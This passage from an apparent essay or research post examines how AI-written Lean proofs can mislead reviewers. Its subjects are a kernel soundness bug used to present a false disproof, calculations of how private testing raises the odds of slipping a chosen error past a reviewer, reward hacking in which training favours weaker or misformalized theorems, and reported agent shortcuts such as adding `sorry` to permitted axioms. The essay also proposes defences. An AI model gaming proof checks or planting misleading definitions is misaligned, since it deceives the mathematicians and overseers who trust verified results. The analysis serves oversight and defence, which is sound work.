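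Comparator did not protect against the fault, according to Lean's release note. Lean4Lean did not either, because its developers had adapted the relevant part from Lean's kernel. Adams warned about this kind of shared code. Lean has since fixed further faults, one of which was also in nanoda.

Kumar thought the two faults came to light so close together by coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had recently become good enough to find such faults. Another case supports this suggestion. Patrick Hulin had found a different kernel fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean had released a fix for it less than a week earlier.

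Nobody has shown that Kumar or the model intended people to believe the disproof, but Kumar may well have used the fault knowingly. Max, one of the post's two authors, writes in a comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in the launch of a company whose work involves a formally verified proof checker. Max adds that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the cheating.

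The incident was a failure of proof checking, and once Lean's developers had fixed the kernel, everyone who updated Lean was protected. Updating Lean can't protect anyone from a misleading definition, because the proofs that use it are valid. The claim also concerned a famous problem, so experts looked at it within days. A definition deep in a large library might not get that attention.

### Accidental and chosen errors

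A reviewer's miss rate is an average over the errors that authors happen to make. Suppose 95% of accidental errors are missing hypotheses, and a reviewer catches 99% of these. The other 5% are misused library conventions, and the reviewer catches 10% of those. Overall, the reviewer catches about 95% of accidental errors. But if an author deliberately makes only the second kind, the reviewer catches 10%.

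Real reviewers also vary in how well they catch errors, as the experiment with Python assertions showed. The share of AnnalsChallenge statements with known errors (22%) therefore doesn't measure how often the same experts would miss an error that someone had chosen to get past them.

An author who can test errors in private has a further advantage. Suppose a reviewer catches each faulty version of a definition with probability 0.95, independently of the others. If the author tries 50 versions, the reviewer catches all of them with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the author has a 92% chance of finding at least one that passes.

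| Versions tried | Reviewer catches 95% | Reviewer catches 99% | Reviewer catches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 87% | 18% |

Each percentage is the author's chance of finding a faulty version that passes review. To keep this chance to 5% when the author makes 50 attempts, the reviewer has to catch about 99.9% of faulty versions.

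The 92% depends on several assumptions. If all 50 versions involve the same misunderstanding, the reviewer might catch all of them or none. The author's chance of getting one past the reviewer would then be 5%, however many versions there were.

The calculation also assumes that any version that passes in private will pass the real review. This is reasonable if the reviewer has a blind spot, but not if the reviewer was unlucky. If every miss were bad luck, the reviewer would still have a 95% chance of catching the chosen version the second time, so private testing would be useless. Most reviewers probably miss errors for both reasons, which puts the author's chance of success between 5% and 92%. An author who understands the reviewer well could do better, because the versions would not be random guesses.

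Finally, the author needs private access to the reviewer or to a good imitation. If every attempt had to be a public pull request, the author would be rejected an average of 19 times before the first success, and maintainers would probably become suspicious. Tau Ceti's contributors start AI reviews from their own command lines. This helps honest authors correct their mistakes, but it may also let dishonest ones learn what reviewers miss.

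### Training that rewards finished proofs

An AI system could produce chosen errors without any plan to deceive. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model make many attempts at a task and adjust it to repeat whatever earned a reward. Suppose the model writes its own definitions, statement and proof, and earns a reward whenever the code compiles. If it can prove the intended theorem once in 100 attempts but a much weaker version 90 times, training will favour the weaker version. If an AI reviewer also has to approve the code, training will favour wrong versions that the reviewer misses. This is like testing versions in private, but with far more attempts.

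Some agents have already changed a task when it became difficult. Codex moved unreasonable assumptions around after Srinivas objected to them, and an agent in the MIP∗ = RE project added `sorry` to a list of permitted axioms. These cases show that agents take shortcuts, but not that any agent meant to mislead a reviewer.

Max and his co-author Thomas, who works on Lean at the Mathlib Initiative, have bet $256 on a related question. Max wins if, within a year of their post, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but contains a flaw, and experienced Lean users who discuss the proof take at least 48 hours to find it. The flaw can be a subtle misformalization or a fault in Lean.

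Max expects this because reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and Lean is an attractive environment for training them. Thomas also expects models to cheat, but thinks the Lean community would catch them sooner. Lean users can inspect a proof in many ways, and code that interferes with Lean usually has to do something conspicuous.

Thomas argues well about attacks on the software, but he concedes that he says little about misformalization. A misleading definition can be ordinary code, so there may be nothing conspicuous to find. The bet also would not settle whether a model had intended to deceive anyone, since an accidental misformalization would count too.

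### Limiting the author's control over meaning

People can protect a theorem's meaning by writing its top-level statement themselves, as they did for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If the statement uses only definitions that people already trust, an AI system that writes the proof cannot change that meaning.

This doesn't protect against mistakes in the human-written statement. If the statement is accidentally vacuous, an honest prover would report the problem, but a dishonest one could submit the trivial proof and take the credit. A search for easy proofs, like the one in AnnalsChallenge, should therefore use a different system from the prover.

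Many theorems need new definitions, and it helps to keep these few and short. The two Flyspeck definitions that Adams read take fewer than ten lines, so several people could check them independently. A short definition can still mislead a reader who doesn't know the library's conventions, as `⊤` misled an experienced mathematician. Some subjects also need long definitions, and Buzzard estimated 5,600 lines for the classification of finite simple groups.

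Max and Thomas recommend treating new definitions as suspiciously as mathematicians treat new axioms. A bad definition can make a trivial theorem look important, although it can't make every statement provable, as a bad axiom can. A theorem depends on far more definitions than axioms, so a counterpart of `#print axioms` for definitions would be most useful if it showed only those from outside trusted libraries.

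An auditor can also require the author to prove that a complicated definition is equivalent to a simple one. Suppose an AI system defines prime numbers through a fast but complicated algorithm. A person can write the ordinary definition, that a number greater than 1 is prime if its only divisors are 1 and itself, and have the AI prove that the two definitions agree for every number. Once Lean accepts the proof, the auditor can rely on the AI's definition without reading the algorithm.

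Pollack suggested proving how rival definitions are related, mainly so that mathematicians could use whichever suited them. When the author may be dishonest, someone else has to write the second definition, because an author who wrote both could put the same error in each. For an advanced concept, even the plainest definition may be long, and the auditor might make a mistake in it.

### Tests and reviewers the author cannot predict

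An author who knows the test lemmas in advance can write a definition that is right in those cases and wrong elsewhere. The auditor should therefore choose at least some tests after the author has submitted the definition and can no longer change it. Pollack makes a similar point about proofs that involve random choices. Someone who makes those choices by tossing a coin has reason to believe the result, but a written record of the tosses proves nothing to anyone else, because its author could have invented them.

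Random tests are good at finding common errors. If a definition is wrong in 10% of cases, 30 random tests have only about a 4% chance of all missing the error. But if it is wrong in one case in a million, they will almost certainly miss it. The auditor should also deliberately test zero, the empty set and other special cases.

A test doesn't need to be kept secret if it determines the definition completely, as the four equations for the Moore–Penrose inverse do. An author who knows these equations in advance still can't prove them for a wrong definition. For a new concept, however, someone first has to work out which theorem would determine the definition.

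Authors should also be unable to simulate at least some of the reviewers. A library could use outside experts, models that contributors can't access, and private instructions for AI reviewers. But secrecy makes it harder for honest authors to fix problems before submission and for outsiders to judge how good the review is. Even with secrecy, authors can learn from each rejection, and a capable model might predict what a similar model will miss.

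An author who wants to mislead can't test a definition on a reviewer that doesn't exist yet, so a library should re-examine its most important definitions whenever much better models become available. But people may build thousands of theorems on a bad definition in the meantime.

### Formal proofs as oversight of stronger systems

Despite these risks, formal proof may help people supervise AI systems that are better at mathematics than they are. Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that people can't keep up with everything models write, but don't have to. Lean can check the long argument while people check the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. This division of work becomes more important as model-written arguments become too difficult for experts.

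This argument works very well for Fermat's Last Theorem, whatever the agents that wrote the proof intended. It is much weaker when the statement depends on thousands of lines that the same agents wrote. Miranda warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all.

Miranda also suggests that mathematics could express most of what people care about, perhaps even love. If so, a proof assistant could help check many claims outside mathematics. Mathematicians agree on what a prime number is, so they can tell whether a formal definition of it is right. But love and harm have no accepted definitions to compare with the formal ones, so a dishonest author would have much more freedom to choose a convenient version.

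Someone also has to know which properties to ask for. Suppose a company asks an AI system to prove that a program never sends customers' records to outsiders. The proof could be valid and every definition could be exactly what the company intended, but the program might still delete the records, because nobody asked for a proof that it wouldn't.
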